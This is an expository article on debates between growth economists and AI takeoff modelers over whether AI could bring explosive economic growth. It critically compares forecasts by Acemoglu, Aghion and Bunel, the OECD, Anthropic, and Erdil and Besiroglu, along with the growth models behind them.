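# Debates between growth economists and AI takeoff modelers over explosive economic growth

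## What the two sides forecast and the growth theory they share

Growth economists and takeoff modelers disagree about how much artificial intelligence (AI) will speed up the economy. Growth economists, who study why output rises over decades and how fast, mostly expect a modest gain. Takeoff modelers, a smaller and newer group, model how fast AI capability and its economic effects would accelerate, mainly from trends in computing power, algorithms and investment. Many of them think advanced AI could bring explosive growth, about ten times the modern rate. Since 2021 the two groups have reviewed each other's reports, debated in print and answered the same surveys.

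The two sides' published forecasts differ widely. *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, gives a range of 0.1 to 30 percentage points for AI's addition to yearly growth over the coming decade. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, by the economist Cunningham (2025), lists the yearly addition in each of fourteen forecasts from 2023 to 2025. The lowest, 0.07 points, is from Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist and Nobel laureate. Twelve of the fourteen are 2.8 points or less, including estimates from the Penn Wharton Budget Model (a forecasting group at the University of Pennsylvania), the IMF, the OECD and Goldman Sachs. The other two are 18 points, from a scenario by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, and 30 points, from GATE, a model that the research institute Epoch AI released in March 2025.

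The twelve low figures are also less independent than they look. IMF economists and a study for the European Central Bank reused Acemoglu's method, and the Bank for International Settlements took its assumed productivity boost from Goldman Sachs and one other paper on the list.

### What the forecasts measure

Much of the spread comes from forecasters answering different questions. Seven of the forecasts, as Cunningham summarises them:

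| Forecast | Figure | Quantity | Place | Period and AI assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.07 points a year | TFP | US | Ten years; AI affects 4.6% of tasks |
| Penn Wharton | 0.15 points a year | Productivity and GDP | US | To 2035; no new products |
| IMF | 0.2 points a year | Productivity | Europe | Five years |
| OECD (2024) | 0.25–0.6 points a year | TFP | US | Ten years |
| Goldman Sachs | 1.5 points a year | Labour productivity | US | Ten years, starting once adoption is widespread |
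| Korinek and Suh | 18% a year | Output | Stylised advanced economy | AI can do every task within 20 years |
| GATE | 30% a year | Gross world product | World | By 2035, on default settings |

Total factor productivity (TFP) is the part of output that the quantities of labour and capital do not explain. A gain in TFP makes new equipment more worth buying, so GDP rises by more than TFP. The OECD's economists report both TFP growth of 0.25 to 0.6 points and the corresponding labour productivity growth of 0.4 to 0.9 points. Acemoglu's study is cited with different numbers for the same reason. His 0.07 points a year add up to 0.71% of TFP over the decade. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) turns the study into a scenario with 0.12 points of extra GDP growth a year, while Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, cite it as less than 2% of US GDP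 over ten years.

AI Frontiers describes Acemoglu's and Korinek's forecasts as 25-fold apart, but that ratio compares Acemoglu's total for ten years (0.71%) with Korinek's growth for a single year (18%). On an annual basis, the ratio is about 250. Even the annual ratio compares different quantities, because Acemoglu's figure is an addition to TFP growth and Korinek's is the GDP growth rate of the whole economy.

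The bigger difference is the AI each forecaster has in mind. Acemoglu considers the effect of AI on the small share of tasks that he expects firms to hand over to it profitably within a decade. Korinek and Suh work out what would follow if machines learned to do everything, without predicting that this will happen on schedule. GATE's results also depend on its settings. Ege Erdil, its lead author, has said that he does not personally expect US growth to average 30% over the next ten years. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked five groups, including economists and employees of AI companies, for all-things-considered forecasts. The median forecast in each group was US growth of about 2.5% a year.

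So a person could consistently accept both Acemoglu's number for the next decade and Korinek and Suh's for a world in which machines do all the work. But the two sides disagree even when they assume the same kind of AI. In *The Great Inflection?* (2023), Clancy and Besiroglu agreed to discuss only AI that can do most or all of what people now do, and still took opposite sides on explosive growth.

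### What counts as explosive

Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, defined explosive growth as growth of more than 30% a year in gross world product (GWP), the value of all final goods and services the world produces in a year. He asked whether this would happen before 2100. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, kept the 30% threshold but also required GWP to exceed 130% of its highest value in any earlier year, so that a rebound from a catastrophe would not count. Clancy and Besiroglu required growth of at least ten times the past century's annual rate, or about 20% a year by their estimate, for at least a decade.

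These figures all come from applying "ten times faster" to different starting points. World output grows by roughly 3% a year, and ten times that is 30%. GDP per person in the United States has grown by roughly 2% a year, and ten times that is 20%. In the debate, Clancy used 20% to mean growth per person, while Besiroglu used it to mean growth in gross world product.

An economy doubles in about 23 years at 3% annual growth, 3.8 years at 20%, and 2.6 years at 30%. Ten years at 20% multiply output about sixfold, which would take roughly 90 years at 2%. Ten years at 30% multiply it almost fourteenfold. A decade at 25% would count as explosive under Clancy and Besiroglu's definition but not under the 30% definition, and a single year at 31% would count only under the 30% definition. Korinek and Suh's 18% falls short of both. An economist who expected 15% growth would still count as a sceptic,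 even though that is above the East Asian peak of about 12%.

### Ideas, people and increasing returns

Both camps use the same body of theory, semi-endogenous growth. In *Does Advanced AI Lead to 10x Faster Economic Growth?*, Clancy described himself as the sceptic but said that "pretty mainstream models of economic growth" imply the claim he doubts. The host of Epoch AI's podcast *Epoch After Hours* likewise remarked that most discussion of AI and explosive growth has stayed within this one family of models.

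In these models, output comes from capital (machines, buildings, tools), labour and ideas. A bakery owner can bake twice as much bread by opening a second shop with as many ovens and bakers as the first. She does not have to invent the recipe again, because any number of bakers can use it at once. The economist Paul Romer built his account of growth on this property of ideas. If a whole economy doubles its capital and labour, output doubles even with no new ideas. But an economy with twice the people and equipment can also do more research, and everyone can use the results, so output more than doubles. Economists call this increasing returns to scale.

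According to Davidson, for most of history this produced a loop in which more ideas led to more output, more output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. Growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3% a year, then only a few hundred to reach 3%. The loop broke around 1880, when richer families began to have fewer children, so extra output no longer led to extra workers. In the models' terms, labour stopped being an accumulable input, one that a society can expand by reinvesting its output, while machines remained accumulable.

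Ideas also get harder to find. Erdil and Besiroglu use a standard equation for this:

growth rate of A ∝ R^λ / A^φ

Here A is the level of technology (measured as TFP) and R is research effort. The exponent λ measures the return to extra research effort at a given moment, and φ measures how much each advance raises the difficulty of the next. If R is constant, A keeps rising but ever more slowly. For steady growth, R^λ must rise as fast as A^φ, so A grows at λ/φ times the growth rate of R. Erdil and Besiroglu use a λ/φ of about 0.32 for the US economy, taken from work by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. At that ratio, research effort growing 4% a year supports TFP growth of about 1.3% a year.

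Slow population growth therefore holds modern growth down. Rich countries have put a rising share of their people into research, and the number of researchers has grown exponentially over the past 80 years, while growth in GDP per person has stayed constant. But the research workforce cannot outgrow the population indefinitely, and human populations cannot grow by more than a few percent a year. The theory therefore fits growth of around 2%. It also implies that growth will slow as populations level off. Davidson took this seriously enough to call stagnation this century highly plausible, alongside explosive growth.

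With a fixed number of human workers, Erdil and Besiroglu's values imply that output rises with capital to the power 0.3, since labour accounts for the other 0.7. Spending more on research adds 0.32 to the exponent through better ideas. The sum, 0.62, is below 1, so reinvestment has diminishing returns and growth cannot sustain itself. If money can also buy workers, in the form of AI systems running on chips, and these can do all the work, then investment expands labour too. That adds labour's 0.7 and raises the sum to 1.32. Doubling every input that money can buy then multiplies output by about 2.5, which pays for a more than proportional expansion in the next round, so the growth rate rises.

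Few economists dispute this algebra, but the theory behind it is open to question. Its fit to the distant past depends on output data that Besiroglu concedes can be unreliable. A rival school, of which Acemoglu is a leading member, attributes growth more to institutions (property rights, courts, political constraints) than to the number of minds at work. Erdil and Besiroglu give this view some weight and say it should lower confidence that more workers, human or digital, would be enough for explosive growth.

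### Tasks that hold back the rest

The sum of 1.32 assumed AI that can do everything. The argument gets harder once machines can do only part of the work, and here too both sides start from the same equation. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, treat AI as the latest stage of an automation that has been going on for 200 years. In their model output comes from a great many tasks, each done by people or by machines:

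Y = (∫ xᵢ^ρ di)^(1/ρ)

Y is output, xᵢ is the amount done of task i, and the integral runs over all tasks, numbered from 0 to 1. The substitution parameter ρ says how easily plenty in one task makes up for scarcity in another. At ρ = 1 the tasks are interchangeable and only their total matters. Below zero every task needs the others, and the further ρ falls, the closer output comes to the level of the scarcest task, much as an assembly line runs at the speed of its slowest station. Aghion and colleagues assume a negative ρ and call such tasks "weak links"; takeoff modelers more often say bottlenecks. (The printed chapter has the sign the wrong way round. Charles Jones's annotated copy corrects it, with thanks to the economist Phil Trammell for catching errors.)

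How much automation can raise output depends heavily on ρ. If machines do half of all tasks in unlimited quantity and people keep doing the other half exactly as before, the ceiling on output is twice its original level at ρ = −1, 1.26 times at ρ = −3, and 16 times at ρ = −0.25. Each ceiling doubles if the displaced workers move to the remaining human tasks. Because every ceiling is finite, half-automation cannot sustain explosive growth forever. Whether it produces explosive growth for a time depends on the speed of automation as well as its extent. A sixteenfold rise within ten years would mean growth of 32% a year, enough to meet any of the definitions above, while the same rise over a century would mean less than 3% a year.

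Aghion and colleagues tie the weak links to an observation by the economist William Baumol. A haircut takes a barber about as long today as it did in 1950, while making a television takes a small fraction of the labour it once did. The barber's pay has to keep up with what he could earn elsewhere, so haircuts have become more expensive relative to televisions. Households do not buy enough extra televisions to offset the lower price, so the share of their spending that goes to televisions shrinks. This is called the Baumol effect. It matters for growth because each sector contributes in proportion to its share of spending, so an industry that expands by 30% a year but takes 2% of spending adds 0.6 percentage points to growth. Agriculture's share of spending has shrunk in this way, and so has manufacturing's in many countries.

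Aghion and colleagues use the same mechanism to explain how so much automation could leave the growth rate almost unchanged. In their model, growth is steady if machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year. In their worked example, people's share of tasks shrinks toward zero, but they still earn about two-thirds of national income because their work is scarce and all production requires it. Takeoff modelers reply that AI need not automate tasks at that steady pace and might eventually automate all of them. The disagreement has continued through several rounds of modelling. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) contrasts recent papers by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, in which weak links slow growth, with a model by Davidson and co-authors in which growth can become explosive despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

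### Who the parties are

The economists who come up most often are Acemoglu, Philippe Aghion of the Collège de France, Benjamin Jones of Northwestern University and Charles Jones of Stanford. The takeoff modelers have worked mostly at Epoch AI and Open Philanthropy. Epoch AI studies trends in AI and the computing power behind it. Erdil and Besiroglu wrote their review there, and Besiroglu was its associate director when he debated Clancy. Open Philanthropy is a grantmaker that has supported AI safety work since 2015, chiefly with money from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. It changed its name in November 2025 to Coefficient Giving (2025).

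The two camps overlap. Both Joneses commented on Davidson's report before publication, and Korinek and Trammell reviewed it in depth. Korinek is an economics professor at the University of Virginia, yet his scenarios are at the explosive end of the range.

Open Philanthropy funded much of the research and debate on explosive growth. It published Davidson's report to help it judge how soon transformative AI might arrive, and therefore where to direct its grants. It also supported Erdil and Besiroglu's review and funded the survey by Karger and colleagues. It employed Matt Clancy, whose opponent in the best-known debate on the subject was a senior figure at an institute whose work it had funded. The researchers it supported did not all agree. Clancy argued against explosive growth, and the survey's median forecasts are far below it. The funding more plausibly influenced which questions researchers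 asked than what they concluded, since a funder worried about extreme outcomes has reason to pay for research on them.

Erdil and Besiroglu now also have a commercial stake. They left Epoch and founded Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate all work, according to the Dwarkesh Podcast, whose host discloses that he has invested in the company. Their review and the debate with Clancy predate Mechanize, but they would profit if investors believed what they have said about growth since then.

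## Acemoglu's estimate and the economists who recalculated it

The lowest forecast on Cunningham's list, Acemoglu's 0.07 points a year, comes from multiplying four numbers. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, Acemoglu (2024) checked some much larger forecasts against what researchers had measured when people used AI at work, and concluded that the measurements did not support figures that large. McKinsey, for example, expected 1.5 to 3.4 points a year from AI and other automation together. Other economists have since put different numbers into Acemoglu's formula. Some of their results are more than ten times his, but none comes near explosive growth.

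### Hulten's theorem and the four numbers

The formula rests on Hulten's theorem, a 1978 result about small improvements in a competitive economy. Under the theorem, the gain in TFP equals the cost saving in the affected tasks times those tasks' share of GDP. If bookkeeping makes up 2% of GDP and software makes it 10% cheaper, TFP rises by 0.2%. The calculation does not require knowing where the spare bookkeepers go or how other prices adjust, because firms in such an economy already put people and machines where they are worth most, and moving a few of them adds almost nothing to the direct saving. The theorem holds whether AI replaces workers or makes them faster.

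Acemoglu needs two numbers for the share of GDP and two for the cost saving:

TFP gain over ten years = exposed share of GDP × share of exposed tasks where AI pays × labour cost saving × labour's share of costs

The exposed share comes from work by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues. They had GPT-4 rate how much of each of 19,265 tasks AI could do. The tasks came from O*NET, an American database of what each occupation involves. Acemoglu counted only tasks rated above 50% and weighted occupations by their total wages, which gave an exposed share of 20% of the economy.

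A task can be exposed in this sense even if using AI for it would cost more than paying a person. To estimate the share of exposed tasks where AI would be cost-effective, Acemoglu used a study of computer vision (software that interprets images) by Maja Svanberg and colleagues. They found that computer vision would be cost-effective in 23% of the tasks it could do. Acemoglu applied the 23% to every kind of AI because he had no other estimate, and he admits that this is "not an innocuous step".

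The labour saving of 27% is the average from two experiments. In one, by Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang, people with ChatGPT finished short professional writing tasks 40% faster. In the other, by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues, customer service staff with an AI assistant resolved queries 14% faster. In a third experiment, programmers using the coding assistant GitHub Copilot finished 56% faster. Acemoglu left it out because the programmers all did a single well-defined task of a kind that the tool was unusually good at.

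Acemoglu calculates that wages make up 53.5% of the affected industries' costs, so saving 27% of labour costs saves 14.4% of all costs.

Multiplying 0.200 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 gives 0.0066, a rise in TFP of 0.66% over ten years. Acemoglu puts the annual gain at about 0.064 percentage points. The better-known figure of 0.07 comes from an earlier working paper, which used an exposed share of 0.199 and a labour share of 0.57 and estimated a ten-year gain of about 0.7%.

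He also tried more generous inputs. Including the Copilot experiment raises the ten-year gain to 0.89%. Assuming the cost of computer vision falls by 10% a year, which he considers quite aggressive, raises the share of tasks where AI is cost-effective to 30% and the gain to about 0.9%.

Acemoglu thinks even 0.66% is probably too high, because the experiments tested AI on tasks that are easy to learn. His example of an easy task is boiling an egg, where success is easy to see and depends on a few simple actions. Finding the cause of a persistent cough is hard to learn, because there are many possible causes and no large, reliable record of correct diagnoses. AI trained on what doctors usually do would tend to perform like an average doctor, so the gains would be smaller.

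To allow for this, he and a research assistant sorted the exposed tasks by their verbs and descriptions, then trained a statistical model to classify the rest. Easy tasks made up 73% of the exposed work, measured by wages. For the hard tasks he assumed a labour saving of 7%, half of what Brynjolfsson and colleagues had found in customer service. This lowers the total to 0.53%. He acknowledges that the 7% is a guess, since AI had hardly been used for such work.

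If the capital stock grows in step with productivity, Acemoglu expects GDP to be 0.93% to 1.16% higher after ten years. With a large investment boom, the figure is 1.4% to 1.56%, though he points out that households would have to consume less to fund the additional machines.

### What Acemoglu leaves out

These figures cover two ways AI could raise productivity, by taking over people's tasks and by helping people do them better. Acemoglu names three more but deliberately leaves them out.

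AI could improve work that machines already do, which Acemoglu calls the deepening of automation. He leaves this out of his estimate because generative AI affects different tasks from those that robots and earlier software took over. But he intends the estimate to cover all AI, including computer vision, and machine learning is already used in all three of his examples of deepening, which are IT security, inventory control and quality control. His reason for leaving deepening out is therefore weak.

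AI could also create new tasks and products. Acemoglu accepts that these can add more to productivity than savings on existing tasks, and that they mattered for electricity and the internet. He leaves them out of his estimate partly because they are hard to measure and partly because he thinks the industry is focusing on automation and advertising instead.

He does, however, put a number on harmful new tasks. In an experiment he cites, students would have accepted an average of $53 a month to give up TikTok or Instagram, but would have paid $19 a month to get everyone they knew off the platform. Applying that ratio to revenue worth 2% of GDP, he calculates that AI could add 2% to measured GDP while making people 0.72% worse off. He calls the exercise very speculative and leaves it out of his 0.66% estimate. Still, the article is one-sided because he gives a figure for the bad new tasks and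 none for the good ones.

Third, the estimate omits AI that speeds up scientific research. Acemoglu doubts that this will matter much within ten years and gives it a single sentence, although takeoff modelers consider it one of the main routes to faster growth.

Acemoglu's estimate is also limited because he holds AI's abilities nearly fixed. He applies the savings measured in the writing experiment, which used ChatGPT-3.5, and the coding experiment, which used an assistant built on GPT-3, for a whole decade. Unlike the savings, the exposed share of tasks allows for future tools, because Eloundou and colleagues also counted tasks that future software built on language models might affect.

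Other omissions have the opposite effect. Firms often have to reorganise before they benefit from new technology, and one study that Acemoglu cites put the delay for digital technology at 20 years or more. He also notes that fewer than 1.5% of American businesses had invested in AI in 2019, though that figure predates ChatGPT by three years and is a poor guide to the 2030s.

Acemoglu's calculation is a reasonable estimate of what the AI of 2023 could save on the work people were doing at the time. As a forecast of AI's total effect on productivity by 2034, it is more likely to be too low than too high. Slow adoption could reduce the 0.66% gain to nothing, but each of the three channels he leaves out could add more than 0.66%.

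### Aghion and Bunel's two estimates

In *AI and Growth* (2024), Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, an economist at the Banque de France, reached higher figures than Acemoglu's in two ways. They first looked at how much earlier technologies had raised growth.

Aghion and Bunel suppose that AI will raise productivity growth about as much as electricity and computers did. Electricity took about thirty years to affect productivity. Early factories drove all their machines from one central shaft, so managers had to arrange the machines around it. In the 1910s small electric motors gave each machine its own power, which let factories lay out their work as assembly lines. Labour productivity growth in Europe then rose by 1.3 points, from 1.8% a year in 1899–1913 to 3.1% in 1921–1932. In the United States it rose by 0.8 points, from 1.4% a year in 1984–1995 to 2.2% in 1996–2007, when computers and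 the internet spread. Machine learning took off in the 1990s, so a thirty-year delay would put AI's gains in the 2020s.

The comparison credits each technology with all of the acceleration, although other things also changed in those years. Growth later fell below its starting rate, to 1.4% in Europe from 1933 to 1938 and 1.0% in the United States from 2008 to 2017. Electric motors largely improved work that machines were already doing, so the historical estimate includes the deepening of automation, which Acemoglu's formula omits. The two methods would therefore give different answers even if everyone agreed on the inputs.

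For their second estimate, Aghion and Bunel kept Acemoglu's formula and reconsidered each input. They worked from his earlier working paper.

| Factor | Acemoglu, working paper | Acemoglu, published | Aghion and Bunel | Aghion and Bunel ÷ working paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed share | 0.199 | 0.200 | 0.60 | 3.0 |
| Share where AI pays | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.50 | 2.2 |
| Labour cost saving | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.40 | 1.5 |
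| Labour share | 0.57 | 0.535 | 0.57 | 1.0 |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.7% | 0.66% | 6.8% | 9.7 |
| TFP gain in points a year | 0.07 | 0.064 | 0.68 | 9.7 |

The results differ almost tenfold because the three changes multiply. Each change alone would raise the working paper's annual gain of 0.07 percentage points to 0.21 with the higher exposed share, 0.15 with the higher share of tasks where AI is cost-effective, or 0.10 with the higher cost saving.

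The exposed share of 0.60 comes from Pizzinelli and colleagues at the IMF, who looked at the abilities that jobs require. It is a share of tasks, while the formula uses a share of GDP. Aghion and Bunel acknowledge this and assume that the two are close, as long as exposed tasks are not concentrated in a few sectors. More worryingly, a measure broad enough to include 60% of tasks probably includes many where AI helps only a little. Acemoglu counted these as zero. Aghion and Bunel apply the same 40% saving to all of them, though the experiments behind the 40% tested AI on work that suited it. The other two studies they consulted put the exposed share at 19.9% and 18.5%, close to Acemoglu's figure, so the threefold increase depends on one of the three sources.

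**Share where AI pays.** Aghion and Bunel have the stronger argument here. They point out that Svanberg and colleagues calculated the 23% at current costs, so using it for the next ten years assumes that AI gets no cheaper. Svanberg and colleagues also projected that computer vision would pay in about half of the tasks after ten years if costs fell by 22% a year, and in about 80% if they fell by 50% a year.

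Aghion and Bunel chose the 22% path because Tamay Besiroglu and Marius Hobbhahn, in a report for Epoch AI, had estimated that computing costs were falling at that rate. Besiroglu is the researcher who argued against Clancy in favor of explosive growth. A takeoff modeler's measurement therefore more than doubled a mainstream growth estimate.

Acemoglu knew of the 22% figure and explained in a footnote why he did not use it in his main estimate. Cheaper chips do not make AI cheaper at the same rate, because programming and data also cost money and the current design of AI models has limits. These are good reasons to expect costs to fall by less than 22% a year, but not to assume they won't fall at all, so on this point his alternative figure of about 0.9% looks more defensible than the 0.66% he features.

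Aghion and Bunel estimate a larger average labour cost saving than Acemoglu because they include the Copilot experiment he excluded and use a later result from the customer service study, where the gain was 14% in the first month but about 25% after three. Adding the Copilot result while leaving customer service at 14% would raise the average to about 37%, so most of the increase comes from Copilot. It is debatable whether that result belongs in the average, since the saving on one small programming exercise may be a poor guide to savings for accountants or managers.

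Aghion and Bunel get a range of 0.07 to 1.24 points a year by using the lowest and highest plausible values of each input. Their estimate of 0.68, which they call the median, comes from one chosen set of inputs. One of those inputs, 0.40, is the top of its range (0.27 to 0.40), and another, 0.60, is close to the top of its range (0.185 to 0.68). Using the midpoint of every range gives about 0.43 points a year.

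Aghion and Bunel mention two larger uncertainties that they do not try to quantify. AI might help to produce new ideas, which would raise growth for longer. But a few large companies control much of the data and computing power that AI needs. Aghion and Bunel think that similar dominance by companies such as Google and Amazon discouraged new firms after the computing boom and slowed growth. They think this could happen sooner with AI because those companies are dominant from the start.

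### The OECD's and Anthropic's versions

Economists at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, also built on Acemoglu's method. In *Miracle or Myth?*, Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2024) start from the large gains that individual workers have shown in customer service, consulting and software development, and ask what these imply for a whole economy. They first estimated 0.25 to 0.6 points a year and have since raised that range. The Japanese blogger himaginary (2025), in *奇跡か伝説か?*, quotes the abstract of a later version, which gives 0.3 to 0.9 points.

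In a companion study, *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*, Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025) apply the method to the G7 countries sector by sector. They combine the measured gains and each activity's exposure to AI with three scenarios for how quickly firms adopt it. They expect AI to add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth in countries such as the United States and Britain, where finance and information technology are large and adoption is likely to be wide. In several other G7 countries, the expected gain is up to 50% smaller. A single global figure would hide these differences, even if the technology were the same everywhere.

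The highest central estimate comes from *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025), by the AI company Anthropic. It uses records of what people did with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, instead of the handful of experiments. The researchers took 100,000 conversations and had Claude estimate how long each piece of work would have taken a competent professional alone, and how long it took with AI. By these estimates, the work would have taken about 90 minutes on average without AI, and the average time saving was 80%. The researchers matched the conversations to O*NET tasks, weighted each task by the wages paid for it, and assumed no gain from tasks that never came up.

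They calculate that if every American firm adopted the AI of 2025 over ten years, labour productivity would grow by an extra 1.8 percentage points a year and total factor productivity (TFP) by an extra 1.1. Software developers would account for 19% of the gain, while restaurants, construction and retail would contribute very little.

The 80% saving is much larger than anything Acemoglu or Aghion and Bunel used, and there are reasons to doubt it. Claude has no record of the time people spend checking and correcting its work after a conversation ends. People also tend to bring a chatbot the jobs it is good at. The controlled experiments that Anthropic lists for comparison found savings of 14% to 56%, and in one case people became slower. The researchers tested Claude's time estimates on 1,000 software tasks with known durations, and its rankings were nearly as accurate as the developers' own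 (a correlation of 0.44 with the true times, against 0.50). This gives some support to its estimates of how long tasks take without AI, at least for software, but it does not test the estimates of time saved. Anthropic also gains commercially from a high number, though it lists most of these problems itself.

Another part of the difference comes from how Anthropic measures a gain. A person who needs 80% less time can do five times as much, and Anthropic uses the natural logarithm of five, about 1.6, in the formula. Acemoglu's method would use 0.8. The two measures are almost identical for a saving of 5%, and Hulten's theorem is reliable only for changes about that small.

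If every task had the average saving of 80%, using 0.8 would cut Anthropic's labour productivity figure from 1.8 points to about 0.9. The better choice depends on how easily tasks substitute for one another. Acemoglu assumes a degree of substitutability equivalent to ρ = −1 in the equation of Aghion, Jones and Jones. At that value, a fivefold speed-up in a small group of tasks saves about 1.1 times their share of costs, which would put Anthropic's figure at about 1.2 points.

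### Why none of these estimates is explosive

Every estimate made with the formula is of a one-time rise in the level of productivity, spread over ten years. In Aghion and Bunel's baseline, TFP ends the decade 6.8% higher than it would have been without AI. Growth returns to its earlier rate once firms have finished adopting AI. Aghion and Bunel call the effect transitory, and Anthropic describes gains of this kind as "significant but bounded". Even if the 12.4% gain at the top of Aghion and Bunel's range arrived in one year, the economy would not reach 20% growth that year, let alone for a decade.

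More generous inputs would not change the conclusion. Suppose that AI could do every task, that using it paid everywhere, and that it eliminated labour costs completely. The first three factors would all be 1, and the formula would give 0.57. A rise of 57% in TFP over ten years is 4.6% a year. Acemoglu multiplies TFP gains by 1.75 to allow for investment, and on that basis GDP would double, which is about 7% a year. (With logarithms, as Anthropic uses them, the formula has no upper limit, but it still describes a single step.)

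The formula produces such low numbers for complete automation because it was never meant for that case. It adds up savings on the work done in the current economy. Hulten's theorem applies to small changes, and a labour force that can multiply is a very large change, so the theorem does not cover the loop in which investment buys AI workers and their output pays for more of them.

The model behind Acemoglu's formula includes something like the same loop, since firms use some of the economy's output to make machines, which then produce more output. Acemoglu notes that output could become infinite this way, and he adds a condition that prevents it. Even without that condition, at the degree of substitution between tasks he prefers, any task that only people can do would keep output finite, however cheap machines became. He and the takeoff modelers therefore disagree about whether such tasks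 will remain, which the 0.66% estimate does not address.

Acemoglu lists a rapid transformation of the whole economy, perhaps close to a "singularity", as one of four things AI might do. He says that nobody can completely rule it out, that no evidence for it has appeared so far, and that his article does not address it. People who cite his estimate as evidence against explosive growth are applying it to a question he excluded from the article.

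The difference between 0.07 and 0.68 points still matters a lot for ordinary policy. Aghion and Bunel note that France's potential productivity growth is about 0.5% a year, so their baseline estimate would more than double that rate, while Acemoglu's would barely show up in the statistics.

### What Acemoglu has said since

Acemoglu's published article came out online in October 2024, four months after Aghion and Bunel's note, and does not cite it. The footnote on computing costs answers their most important argument, but he does not directly reply to their higher exposed share.

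Acemoglu still defends his low estimate, mainly by questioning where larger gains would come from. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* quotes him asking "Where will the new tasks for humans with generative AI come from?" He added that nobody yet knows which applications will really change how people work. The productivity gain it reports, about 0.05 percentage points a year, matches his estimate after the adjustment for hard tasks.

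By 2026 Acemoglu sounded more concerned about AI, though not about its effect on growth. That July he signed "We Must Act Now", a statement by more than 200 economists, including 16 Nobel laureates. The statement warns that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years, and that this could transform the economy more, and much faster, than the Industrial Revolution did. Korinek and Brynjolfsson were among the organisers. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *‘We are driving in the fog’*, a Fortune article, that recent advances have made Acemoglu more worried about near-term disruption. Acemoglu had earlier told Fortune that he found much of the talk about AI and productivity "brainless". Brynjolfsson, whose customer service study supplied one of the numbers in the formula, had told the magazine that many of Acemoglu's projections puzzled him.

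Signing does not commit Acemoglu to a higher forecast, since the statement covers only what AI may and could do. His own comment on it was about the "urgent need to redirect AI" to benefit workers and society. He had ended his 2024 article on the same theme, arguing that much bigger gains were possible if the industry built tools that gave electricians, nurses and teachers reliable information for solving problems, instead of concentrating on systems that hold human-like conversations. But in 2024 he thought AI was unlikely to produce large advances in science within ten years, and he left a wider transformation out of his analysis. In 2026 he signed a warning that such a transformation could come, without giving a new estimate of how much AI would add to growth.

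## Two surveys of the arguments for explosive growth

Erdil and Besiroglu's review, released in September 2023, starts with AI that could do nearly all human work, a case Acemoglu's article set aside. It gives three reasons why such AI might bring explosive growth and nine why it might not. A month later, the economists Trammell and Korinek (2023) released *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, which sorts existing growth models by what they imply once machines can do the work. The two surveys are not fully independent, since Erdil and Besiroglu credit a 2020 draft by Trammell and Korinek with pointing out their own main result.

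### Three routes to faster growth

Erdil and Besiroglu's main argument is that AI would restore the old loop between output, workers and ideas. They show that growth accelerates if

λ/φ + β > 1

As before, λ/φ is the return to research effort, about 0.32. The other term, β, describes how output responds when an economy expands every input that money can buy while its technology stays the same. If AI can do all the work, β is 1 in the standard case, but the loop would keep working unless β fell to 0.68.

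When the sum is exactly 1, growth is steady. When it is above 1, output in the equation becomes infinite on a finite date. No real economy can do that, so the equation must stop holding at some point. The dispute is over whether growth would reach 30% a year before then.

AI could also speed up growth without any new ideas, if people simply built AI workers quickly enough. Erdil and Besiroglu take a standard model with fixed technology, fit it to the American economy of 2019, and find that growth exceeds 30% a year if

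c ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000

Here c is the cost of an AI system that does the work of one average person, and s is the share of output that the economy saves and invests. To estimate c, they start from Joseph Carlsmith's estimate that the human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, and calculate that this much computing costs $15,000. Investing 20% of output would then be enough, and Western countries have often saved that much.

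The result depends heavily on its inputs. Carlsmith's higher estimate of the brain's computing power is ten times as large, and at $150,000 per worker the economy would have to invest all its output. If machines and chips wear out at 30% a year, the required investment doubles to 40% of output. Physical work also needs robots, and the authors cite a price of about $100,000 for an industrial robot.

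The $15,000 figure seems to be a mistake. In the paper's footnote, a chip costs $30,000, uses another $30,000 of electricity over three years, and could run about 1.6 AI workers. An AI worker who lasts three years therefore costs about $37,500, and $15,000 is closer to the price of one year's work. At the higher price, the economy would have to invest about 38% of output even if nothing wore out. The error matters less for AI that arrives in the 2030s or later. If hardware prices halve every 2.5 years, the rate the paper cites, they would fall enough to offset the error in a little over three years.

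The stock of potential AI workers is still small. Trammell and Korinek use the same estimate of the brain's computing power and calculate that Nvidia's chips in early 2026 could run about 10 million of them. That capacity has doubled about every ten months. If the trend held, the number of potential AI workers would match the American labour force of 165 million in around three and a half years.

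The remaining route is a one-off jump in output from rapid automation. If machines do all but a fraction f of tasks, in unlimited quantity, and people concentrate on the rest, output rises by a factor of f^((1−ρ)/ρ), where ρ is the substitution parameter. If people keep 10% of tasks and ρ is −1, output rises 100-fold. That would mean growth of 58% a year if the rise took ten years, but less than 10% a year if it took fifty.

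Erdil and Besiroglu trust this argument least. The supply of machines will be limited, and if AI added only nine times the existing human input to each task, full automation would raise output only tenfold. Their range for ρ, from −1.2 to −0.14, comes from studies of how easily machines replace workers in the American economy. Here ρ measures how easily one task can substitute for another, so those studies are an imperfect guide to its value.

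### Regulation and the pace of automation

Erdil and Besiroglu estimate how likely each of the nine objections is to block explosive growth. They rate five as "unlikely", which they define as 10% to 33%, and four as "very unlikely", or 1% to 10%. In their summary, Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, they single out regulation, slow automation and the difficulty of controlling AI as the strongest objections.

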